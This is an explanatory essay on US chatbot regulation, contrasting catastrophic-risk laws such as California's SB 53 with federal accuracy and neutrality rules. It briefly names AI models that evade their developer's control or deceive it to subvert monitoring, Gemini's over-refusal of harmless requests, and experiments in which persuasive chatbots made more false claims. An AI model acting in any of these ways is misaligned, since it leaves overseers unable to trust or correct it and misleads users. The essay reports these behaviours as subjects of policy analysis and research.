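# Regulating chatbots for safety or for accuracy and neutrality

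## What safety, accuracy and neutrality mean for chatbots

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to written requests in ordinary language. Nearly all chatbots run on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous number of examples how to generate text. Governments regulate chatbots for two purposes. One is to prevent catastrophes, such as a terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, or people losing control of an advanced AI system. The other is to make chatbots' answers factually accurate or politically neutral.

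A government can regulate chatbots both for safety and for accuracy and neutrality, but the two purposes lead to different laws, and sometimes one camp wants to require what another wants to forbid. People use each of the words "safety", "accuracy" and "neutrality" to mean several different things. Distinguishing these meanings won't settle the dispute, but it does prevent a fair amount of misunderstanding.

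### How an answer takes shape

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing, and the model absorbs facts, mistakes and opinions from that text. At this stage developers influence its later answers mainly by choosing the text. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe research on finding hateful passages and dangerous technical information in training text so that developers can remove them.

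A model trained only on raw text continues whatever text it is given and doesn't dependably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers, then have people (or other models) compare its answers, and adjust it toward the ones they prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this works because people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. Most of a chatbot's conversational behavior comes from post-training, including how much it hedges, which requests it declines, and how it responds to questions about abortion. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the raters' own leanings can also influence the model, often without anyone intending it.

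The other layers sit around the finished model:

- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in plain language that the developer places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Developers can use it to tell a model to stay out of subjective political questions, though Fisher and colleagues note that such instructions often fail on coded or indirect wording.
- Filters are separate programs that check the request, the answer or both, and block what they flag. Some use fixed lists and others use trained classifiers. Developers built the common ones to catch dangerous or abusive material, and they are poor at scoring political bias.
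- Web retrieval lets a chatbot search for pages during the conversation and write its answer from them. The answer then depends on which pages the search returns and on whether those pages are right.

A user who gets a refusal can't tell whether post-training, the system prompt or a filter produced it. The difference matters to regulators because a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon but may have to retrain a model to change what it learned from raw text.

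### What a rule can reach

Examiners test the finished product by sending it requests and scoring the answers. The scores reflect the combined effect of every layer, but they don't show which layer is responsible for a result or whether anyone intended it. These models also generate text partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

Disclosure works best for the parts of a chatbot that people can read, such as the system prompt, a list of what the filters block, and a written account of post-training. It works badly for the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, because companies guard them and most readers would learn nothing from them.

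A government can use procurement to set conditions on almost every layer, because a buyer is free to ask for what it likes. The most detailed American example is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), in which Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies what to request from sellers of language models. Agencies must at least ask for the acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a channel for complaints about outputs. Agencies that want more assurance can also ask about training steps that affect factual reliability, system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, the results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to satisfy a government other than the federal one. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The Department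 of Energy (2026) has since issued a letter on applying these terms to its own purchases.

Procurement binds only those who sell to the government. It is also limited because agencies often buy through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained the model.

Courts and agencies can hold a company liable for design choices after the fact, including choices that no test would expose, because they can ask what the company meant to do and what it told its customers. In the United States, the main federal law for this is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. States also have their own laws. Colorado's revised AI law carries civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026).

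The bluntest way to regulate chatbots is for a government to prescribe or forbid certain answers itself, as China's does. A company given such an order will usually adjust its filters and system prompt first, since these are the quickest to change.

### Three things called accuracy

In the ordinary sense, an accurate answer agrees with the facts. Chatbots sometimes "hallucinate", which means they state something false with no sign of doubt. No developer has eliminated this problem, so every chatbot would violate a law that required every answer to be true.

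Faithfulness differs from accuracy because a faithful answer reports what a source says, whether or not the source is right. If a newspaper article gives the wrong year for a treaty, a faithful summary repeats the wrong year and an accurate one corrects it. Vought distinguishes the two when he asks about the "factuality and grounding" of outputs, where grounding is the connection between an answer and its source material. Citations help a user check whether an answer is faithful, but an answer with citations can still be false.

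The third meaning concerns the developer's conduct. In July 2026 the FTC (2026), the agency that enforces Section 5, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It targets companies that steer answers toward an aim their users don't know about. The law firm Steptoe stresses in its summary that, on this reading, hallucinations alone would not violate the law, but deliberate design choices might. For example, a developer that secretly trained its chatbot to leave out inconvenient statistics could violate the law even if every sentence the chatbot produced was true.

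This last meaning is hard to define because developers deliberately alter every chatbot. Some alterations make a model more accurate, such as post-training that stops it from repeating a popular medical myth, so the raw model can't serve as the honest baseline. The FTC's baseline is what a reasonable consumer expects, given how companies advertise. That standard is workable and has a long legal history, but PPC Land observes that the proposal doesn't define where routine safety tuning ends and ideological steering begins.

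### Three things called neutrality

A chatbot might try to be neutral by taking no stance, either refusing to answer or talking around the question. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told that K-12 education serves students between 5 and 18. That answer is nonpartisan but doesn't help the user. They argue that taking no position favors whichever side is already stronger, and a model that refuses one side's questions more than the other's is biased overall even if each refusal looks unbiased.

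Even-handedness means treating mirrored requests alike. A tester asks for an essay in favor of stricter gun laws and another against them, then compares the quality of the two and the willingness to write them. Two fiery essays pass, and so do two refusals. Fisher and colleagues define a close relative that they call uniform neutrality:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

M is the chatbot, x is a request, and K and L are two sets of background information that might come with it, for instance about the user. The chatbot's answer to x should be roughly the same with K as with L. A chatbot fails this test if it flatters self-described conservatives and lectures self-described progressives when they ask the same question.

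Other people use "neutrality" to mean giving competing views equal space. Fisher and colleagues describe a milder version, "reasonable pluralism", in which the chatbot presents all reasonable viewpoints. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and it requires someone to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Strictly equal space can also make an answer less accurate, because two paragraphs of equal length will mislead a reader when nearly all the evidence supports one view.

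These ideals can't all be met at once. A chatbot that writes a persuasive essay for anyone who asks is even-handed, but each essay argues for only one side. Fisher and colleagues rated eight ways of approximating neutrality on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none did well on all five. Refusal did badly on usefulness and control, while reasonable pluralism did badly on safety and clarity. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, but they seem about right.

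The federal purchasing standard matches none of the three. Vought's definition of ideological neutrality bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. Read literally, this allows a model with a declared slant.

### Narrow and wide safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing catastrophes in which an AI system causes or enables mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control. In the wide sense, it means preventing any harm from AI, including biased decisions, fraud and offensive content.

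American policy has used both broad and narrow meanings of safety. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047. The Blueprint, a 2022 White House statement of principles, counts discrimination among the harms a safe system avoids. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was aimed mainly at mass casualties and major financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. President Biden's AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), uses a single sentence to list the dangers of irresponsible use, including fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security.

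Some people who worry about extinction dislike the broad usage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for many years, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that he wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint, replied in the same article that safety work had always been defined broadly and that the narrow definition was new. Yudkowsky was probably describing the small circle that had long used "AI safety" for catastrophic risk, while Nelson was describing academics and the trust-and-safety teams at technology companies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad sense, which counts any project aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research, but they concede that many researchers in the field don't talk or act that way.

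If safety is defined broadly, how a chatbot handles race or vaccines is a safety decision. People who define safety narrowly see it as an editorial or commercial decision, and think that calling it a safety decision makes it seem more urgent than it is.

### The Gemini images

Google faced this disagreement in February 2024, three weeks after it began letting its chatbot Gemini generate images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users posted pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and complained that Gemini apparently refused to depict white people. Google turned the feature off on February 22.

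The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems, such as violent or sexually explicit images, and to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players probably don't want only one ethnicity. This second adjustment failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal.

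Observers classified the same decision differently. Albergotti reported that the industry had come to treat the choice of ethnicities in generated images as part of AI safety. The venture capitalist Mike Solana told him that this confusion of terms was "totally absurd". President Trump later used what Gizmodo took to be the same episode to justify his order on "woke AI". According to the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an unnamed model changed the race or sex of historical figures because its training put diversity ahead of accuracy.

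Gemini's pictures were inaccurate in the ordinary sense, as Google admitted. If Gemini refused to produce images of one group while producing them for others, it was not even-handed. It is less clear whether Google deliberately distorted history. Google deliberately tuned Gemini for variety, but Raghavan denied that the company wanted false historical images, and his explanation that a crude adjustment affected the wrong cases is plausible. A rule against inaccurate output would easily cover the episode, but applying a rule against undisclosed steering would require determining what Google intended and what its users expected.

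The same dispute has since arisen in consumer law. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, under the FTC's proposal, companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups may violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. Supporters of the wide view would call that training a safeguard.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs his order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
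- February 22, 2024: Google pauses Gemini's images of people.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- January 23, 2025: President Trump signs an order revoking earlier AI policies that he considers barriers to innovation.
- February and June 2025: Britain and then the United States rename their AI Safety Institutes, and both drop the word "safety".
- July 23, 2025: Trump signs the order on "woke AI", which covers models that federal agencies buy.
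- December 11, 2025: Vought issues the purchasing instructions that carry out the July order.
- December 11, 2025: Trump directs the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter truthful outputs.
- April 9, 2026: Elon Musk's company xAI sues to block Colorado's 2024 AI law, and PPC Land reports that the Justice Department joins the suit 15 days later.
- May 14, 2026: Colorado enacts a replacement law, by the date that Inside Privacy (2026) gives.
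- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets up voluntary government access to the most capable models before release and authorizes no licensing requirement.
- July 1, 2026: The FTC proposes its policy statement on accuracy.
- December 2026: Companies prepare for Colorado's replacement law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

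### The four positions

- Regulate catastrophic risk and leave answers alone: governments should concentrate on mass death, huge economic damage and loss of control, and let developers and users decide what chatbots say about everything else.
- Require truthful and neutral answers: so many people rely on chatbots for information that governments should stop developers from bending the answers toward an ideology.
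- Treat bias and falsehood as safety problems: discrimination and misinformation injure people already, so safety law should cover them alongside catastrophes.
- Keep government from judging answers: as Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, put it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

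## The case for regulating catastrophic risk and leaving answers alone

People who want special AI laws only for catastrophes argue that a society can live with biased or false answers while it works out what to do about them, but that it can't do the same with an engineered pandemic. They can still accept that such answers do harm.

### Why single out catastrophes

Product law mostly works by trial and error. A product injures people, the victims sue, the company changes the product, and legislators may eventually write a rule. This process works well enough for a chatbot with slanted views on tax policy, since users can notice the slant, journalists can publicize it, and the developer can rewrite the system prompt the same day. But if a chatbot helps someone release a lethal virus, or an AI system permanently escapes its developer's control, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

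Companies also have too little financial reason to prevent such events. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model that causes $1 trillion of damage. Courts can take at most the $100 billion, so people who had no say in the release bear the other $900 billion. The company will tend to spend less on prevention than the damage would justify, and a competitor that spends even less may get to market first. By contrast, a developer whose chatbot lectures its users can expect to lose customers.

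The political argument is that nearly everyone wants to prevent mass death, whatever else they disagree about. There is decent evidence for this from 2026. On April 29 Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for international coordination on AI safety. By late May more than 60 allies of President Trump had signed a letter urging the government to vet all AI models before release, according to *AISN #73*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Illinois legislators passed a catastrophic-risk law by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. It's hard to imagine a law on how chatbots discuss abortion getting that much support.

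Holders of this view also think that mixing catastrophes with disputes over content loses them that support. Several said so in 2024 in Albergotti's article on the widening meaning of AI safety. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for the two subjects, arguing that people usually do better to think about different problems differently. He said that researchers on AI bias had mostly scorned extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every word for it because they wanted to kill efforts to prevent it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on existential risk, said more mildly that people worried about deepfakes should simply talk about deepfakes.

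Albergotti asked readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also preventing discrimination, retraining people who had lost their jobs and cutting carbon emissions. He thought that no single agency could manage all that, and that officials who handled both bioweapons and the diversity of generated images would expose their work on bioweapons to the politics of image diversity.

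Yudkowsky offered little support for his guess about motives, and Alondra Nelson gives a more ordinary account of how the broad definition arose. Events have roughly borne out Albergotti's warning, however. At the time of that warning, the US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that when the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But the administration was then hostile to nearly all AI regulation, so an institute with a narrower mandate might have fared no better.

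Sponsors of recent bills make the same case with less philosophical argument. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, promised in July 2026 that his bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and give developers clear rules. His co-sponsor, Scott Franklin of Florida, praised it for covering only a handful of companies. Both statements appear in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

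### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California acted first when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

SB 53 has two thresholds, one for models and one for companies. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained such a model, or begun to, and whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

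Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
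- commits a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

To count as a catastrophe under SB 53, an event has to reach the law's numerical threshold for harm and be one of the kinds it lists. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people over a year, in 60 separate conversations, that would not count. Nor would a stock market crash, because the law doesn't treat lost share value as property damage.

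New York's RAISE Act originally set a different test, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York has since amended the act, and Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

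### What developers have to do

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the company publishes a report summarizing its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

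Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of these incidents involve an injury or death. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who raise serious concerns with the authorities.

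California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. So the fines do little to make companies bear the cost of a disaster. The law has to work mostly by making information public and giving the state early warning.

SB 53's other weakness is that each company writes its own framework. The law penalizes a developer for breaking its commitments but sets no minimum for how demanding they must be, and vague commitments are harder to break.

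Outside audits could help with this. New York's legislature included them in the RAISE Act, but the provision was dropped after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

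Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the audits start on January 1, 2028, and repeat violations carry a separate penalty. However, the auditors check only whether a company has kept to its own framework, not whether the framework is any good.

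The draft Great American AI Act would go further. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, called it "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet". Its disclosure rules resemble those of California and New York, and it would give CAISI $100 million a year. CAISI would license private auditors to assess whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate and recommend changes. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that they would audit OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. The draft didn't require companies to follow the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told Hashim that the version the two lawmakers introduced would. In exchange, the draft would block state laws on AI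 development for three years.

### Where these laws touch answers

SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, but it does not regulate whether a chatbot's answers are true or politically balanced. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. The auditors in the federal draft would likewise assess precautions against catastrophe, not a chatbot's political neutrality.

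These laws do cover one kind of answer, expert help with a weapon of mass destruction. But SB 53 excludes information already available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Under the law, a chatbot could create a catastrophic risk by working out why a particular nerve agent synthesis failed, but not by repeating an encyclopedia entry on nerve agents.

"Leaving answers alone" is therefore a slight exaggeration, because the law covers answers based on what they enable someone to do, regardless of the opinions they express. This may also help a state defend its safety rules against companies that challenge them as limits on speech.

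### How the Trump administration came to test models

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". By May 2026, Platformer reported, the administration was considering government review of new models before release, an idea its officials had mocked when President Biden pursued it.

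The main reason was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had made available to about 50 companies. It was so good at finding ways to break into software that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, while the National Security Agency (NSA) used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Officials who had thought the warnings were exaggerated could now see what such a model could do. A public backlash against data centers was also putting the administration at odds with its voters.

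Trump nearly dropped the idea, canceling a signing event for the AI order planned for May 21 because, PBS reported, he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Under the White House order, agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The aim is to give operators of critical infrastructure time to fix their systems. Companies may decline all of this, since the order rules out mandatory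 licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless says this is the first time the administration has directly engaged with testing frontier models before release.

The order is narrower than SB 53 because its tests cover only cyberattacks, not bioweapons or loss of control. The tests don't cover accuracy or neutrality either. The order also does little about models that a company uses only internally. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted in Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. California's regular summaries are meant to cover that kind of use.

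For people who want to keep politics out of safety, secrecy is probably the biggest problem with the order. Platformer reported that critics of the planned reviews feared the administration would hold back models whose answers it considered "woke". The order doesn't authorize this. But if officials quietly pressed a company to delay a model, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was hacking ability or politics, because they can't see the tests.

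### The order and the bill in December 2026

The administration finalized its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement "de facto" licensing and noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that leaders of six technology companies had signed a separate accord, which is also voluntary. Federal testing therefore still depends on the companies' cooperation as of early December.

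The Great American AI Act met resistance within hours, as House Democrats rejected it and labor unions, consumer advocates and several AI safety groups opposed it. On July 23 Obernolte and Franklin introduced some of its contents as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the five original cosponsors. The bill keeps the independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic-risk assessments, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the floor by September 17. Congress has enacted neither the broad act nor the FRONTIER Act, and any bill still pending when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

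That leaves the states in charge. Illinois lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three states' laws "essentially a national framework".

### Harms that people already suffer

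Critics of the narrow approach object that AI systems already harm people while legislators spend their time on disasters that haven't happened. They point to software that unfairly turns down loan applicants and scammers who use chatbots to write to pensioners.

Defenders reply that a law on catastrophes can leave other harms to existing laws. A bank that discriminates breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision, and fraud is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses. A law on catastrophes would leave these protections in place, just as OSHA doesn't weaken the laws against discrimination. This is a good reply when an older law fits the harm, but a weaker one when, for instance, a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice and no existing rule clearly makes the developer responsible.

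The federal draft also shows that a narrow law can displace other protections. Hashim noted that its block on state laws could prevent some child-safety bills without providing an adequate federal replacement. This isn't an argument against regulating catastrophes, and the sponsors could have drafted the clause more tightly. But critics have reason to check what a safety bill displaces before they accept the division of labor.

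### Whether the risks are speculative

Mythos has made it much harder to dismiss warnings about cyberattacks as fearmongering, the charge that Sacks and others made against AI safety advocates. Someone can accept that evidence and still doubt Yudkowsky's forecast of human extinction, and the state laws don't depend on that forecast. Their threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, carried out without help from a frontier model, caused about $10 billion in damage by a common estimate.

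The state laws are also fairly cheap. If the risk turns out to be small, companies will have written some reports and paid some auditors. If it is large, the incident reports may give governments a warning they would otherwise not get. This reasoning supports modest rules for people with a wide range of views about the danger. It doesn't justify expensive rules, such as a long pause in development, because the case for those depends much more on how likely a catastrophe is.

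A related worry is that safety rules will make America lose to its rivals. A 2023 essay in City Journal argued that if the safety debate slows the country down enough to lose the race, it will have made humanity "far less safe". That is a serious objection to a pause or a licensing system, but it has little force against SB 53, which lets a company publish its report on the day it releases the model and doesn't require anyone's approval. The federal review takes up to 30 days, and companies can refuse it.

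### Whether the rules favor large firms

Vance suggested in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, and Sacks called the campaign for safety rules a strategy of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones.

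SB 53's thresholds largely address the concern about burdening smaller companies. A startup that has never trained a frontier model has no duties to publish or report under the law. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but it does not need a framework. California's legislature stated in the law that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

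According to NYU Stern, most of the technology lobby fought the Illinois bill, which would be odd if the industry expected to profit from it, but Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the fight. A rule that the two leading developers can tolerate might still be difficult for a company about to cross the threshold, especially if qualified auditors are scarce and expensive.

However, the exemptions weaken the law's protection against catastrophic risk. The California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build a model with today's dangerous capabilities using fewer than 10^26 operations, and the law would not cover it. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds. If the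 state lowers them to cover such models, smaller companies will have a better case that the rules favor their largest competitors.

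## The case for requiring truthful and neutral answers

Supporters of rules on truth and neutrality worry more about chatbots that politely leave things out than about chatbots that lecture people. Opponents of such rules assume that users will notice a slanted chatbot, and that its developer will then correct it or lose customers. This is a fair description of what happens when a chatbot lectures, but users won't complain that a chatbot left out a study if they have never heard of it.

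### Why a hidden slant is hard to notice

If a developer secretly trained a chatbot to cite only the studies that find no job losses from raising the minimum wage, every sentence in its answers might still be true. A user who asked because she didn't know the research couldn't tell what was missing. Critics can read a newspaper with the same slant, but a chatbot's answers are private and their wording changes from one conversation to the next. Someone would have to send many versions of the question and compare the results to establish the slant, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

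Inaccurate or slanted answers matter more because so many people use chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. In a comment to the FTC, State Attorneys General (2026) cited a Pew survey in which one in three Americans under 50 reported using chatbots daily. A handful of companies make the most popular chatbots, so a single decision about post-training can slant what a large part of a country hears about a subject.

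Supporters of rules need only argue that people who rely on a product for facts should know if its maker has designed it to do something else. They don't have to assume that developers are unusually dishonest or accept Elon Musk's claim that a truth-seeking AI would also be a safer one. A company can face pressure to adjust its answers quietly because employees have political views, activists and advertisers complain, and legislators threaten lawsuits.

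### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies from 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, found that chatbots can change people's minds, so a slant in their answers could do harm.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

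The researchers also tested what made a model persuasive. Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in a direct comparison. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the user's opinion most, and sent that reply each time. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older and far larger GPT-4o. Developers can therefore make a chatbot much more persuasive, sometimes at little cost.

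The most persuasive strategy was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

The most persuasive models also got more of their facts wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and found 81 percent of them accurate. They had compared a sample of the model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 19 percent overall.

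The evidence suggests that the models don't persuade by lying. When the researchers instructed one large model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones with identical post-training, so persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A chatbot that made only true claims could therefore probably still shift opinion a good deal by choosing which facts to present.

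In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. The effects on candidate preference were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect lasted for more than a month. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots can shift voter preferences* reports that candidate ratings shifted by nearly four points in the American trials and by more in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that a model had the most effect on people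 who initially opposed its candidate.

In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had instructed them to remain truthful. For people who want neutrality rules, this is one of the more troubling results, because one side's supporters got worse information without the researchers intending to disadvantage anyone.

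In experiments published in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of skilled people. They recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare for about eight hours each. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a later round, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. In a final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

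None of these studies measured the effect of a hidden slant in everyday use. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and most people don't go to a chatbot for a debate. A mild slant in factual answers would presumably have much less effect in any one conversation, but it might have more over several years on people who think they are just looking something up. The experiments show that a company could influence opinion this way at low cost, but not that any company has done so.

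### The federal purchasing rules

The federal government has begun with its own purchases. In Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order on "woke AI", the White House acknowledged that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. But it argued that the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed two Unbiased AI Principles:

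- Truth-seeking: the model must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. It must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favor of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

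The order's only example of a dogma is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Vought's instructions of December 2025 (memo M-26-04) restate the principle without the example. That is an improvement, because a neutrality rule that names only one side's ideas looks like a rule against that side. But the order itself hasn't changed, and an official who wanted to apply the rule unevenly could still cite it.

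The memo works mainly through contracts and paperwork. Every new request for bids on a language model must require compliance with the two principles, regardless of how the agency plans to use the model. The agency must also get enough information from the vendor to judge whether the model complies, starting with the acceptable-use policy and other basic documents.

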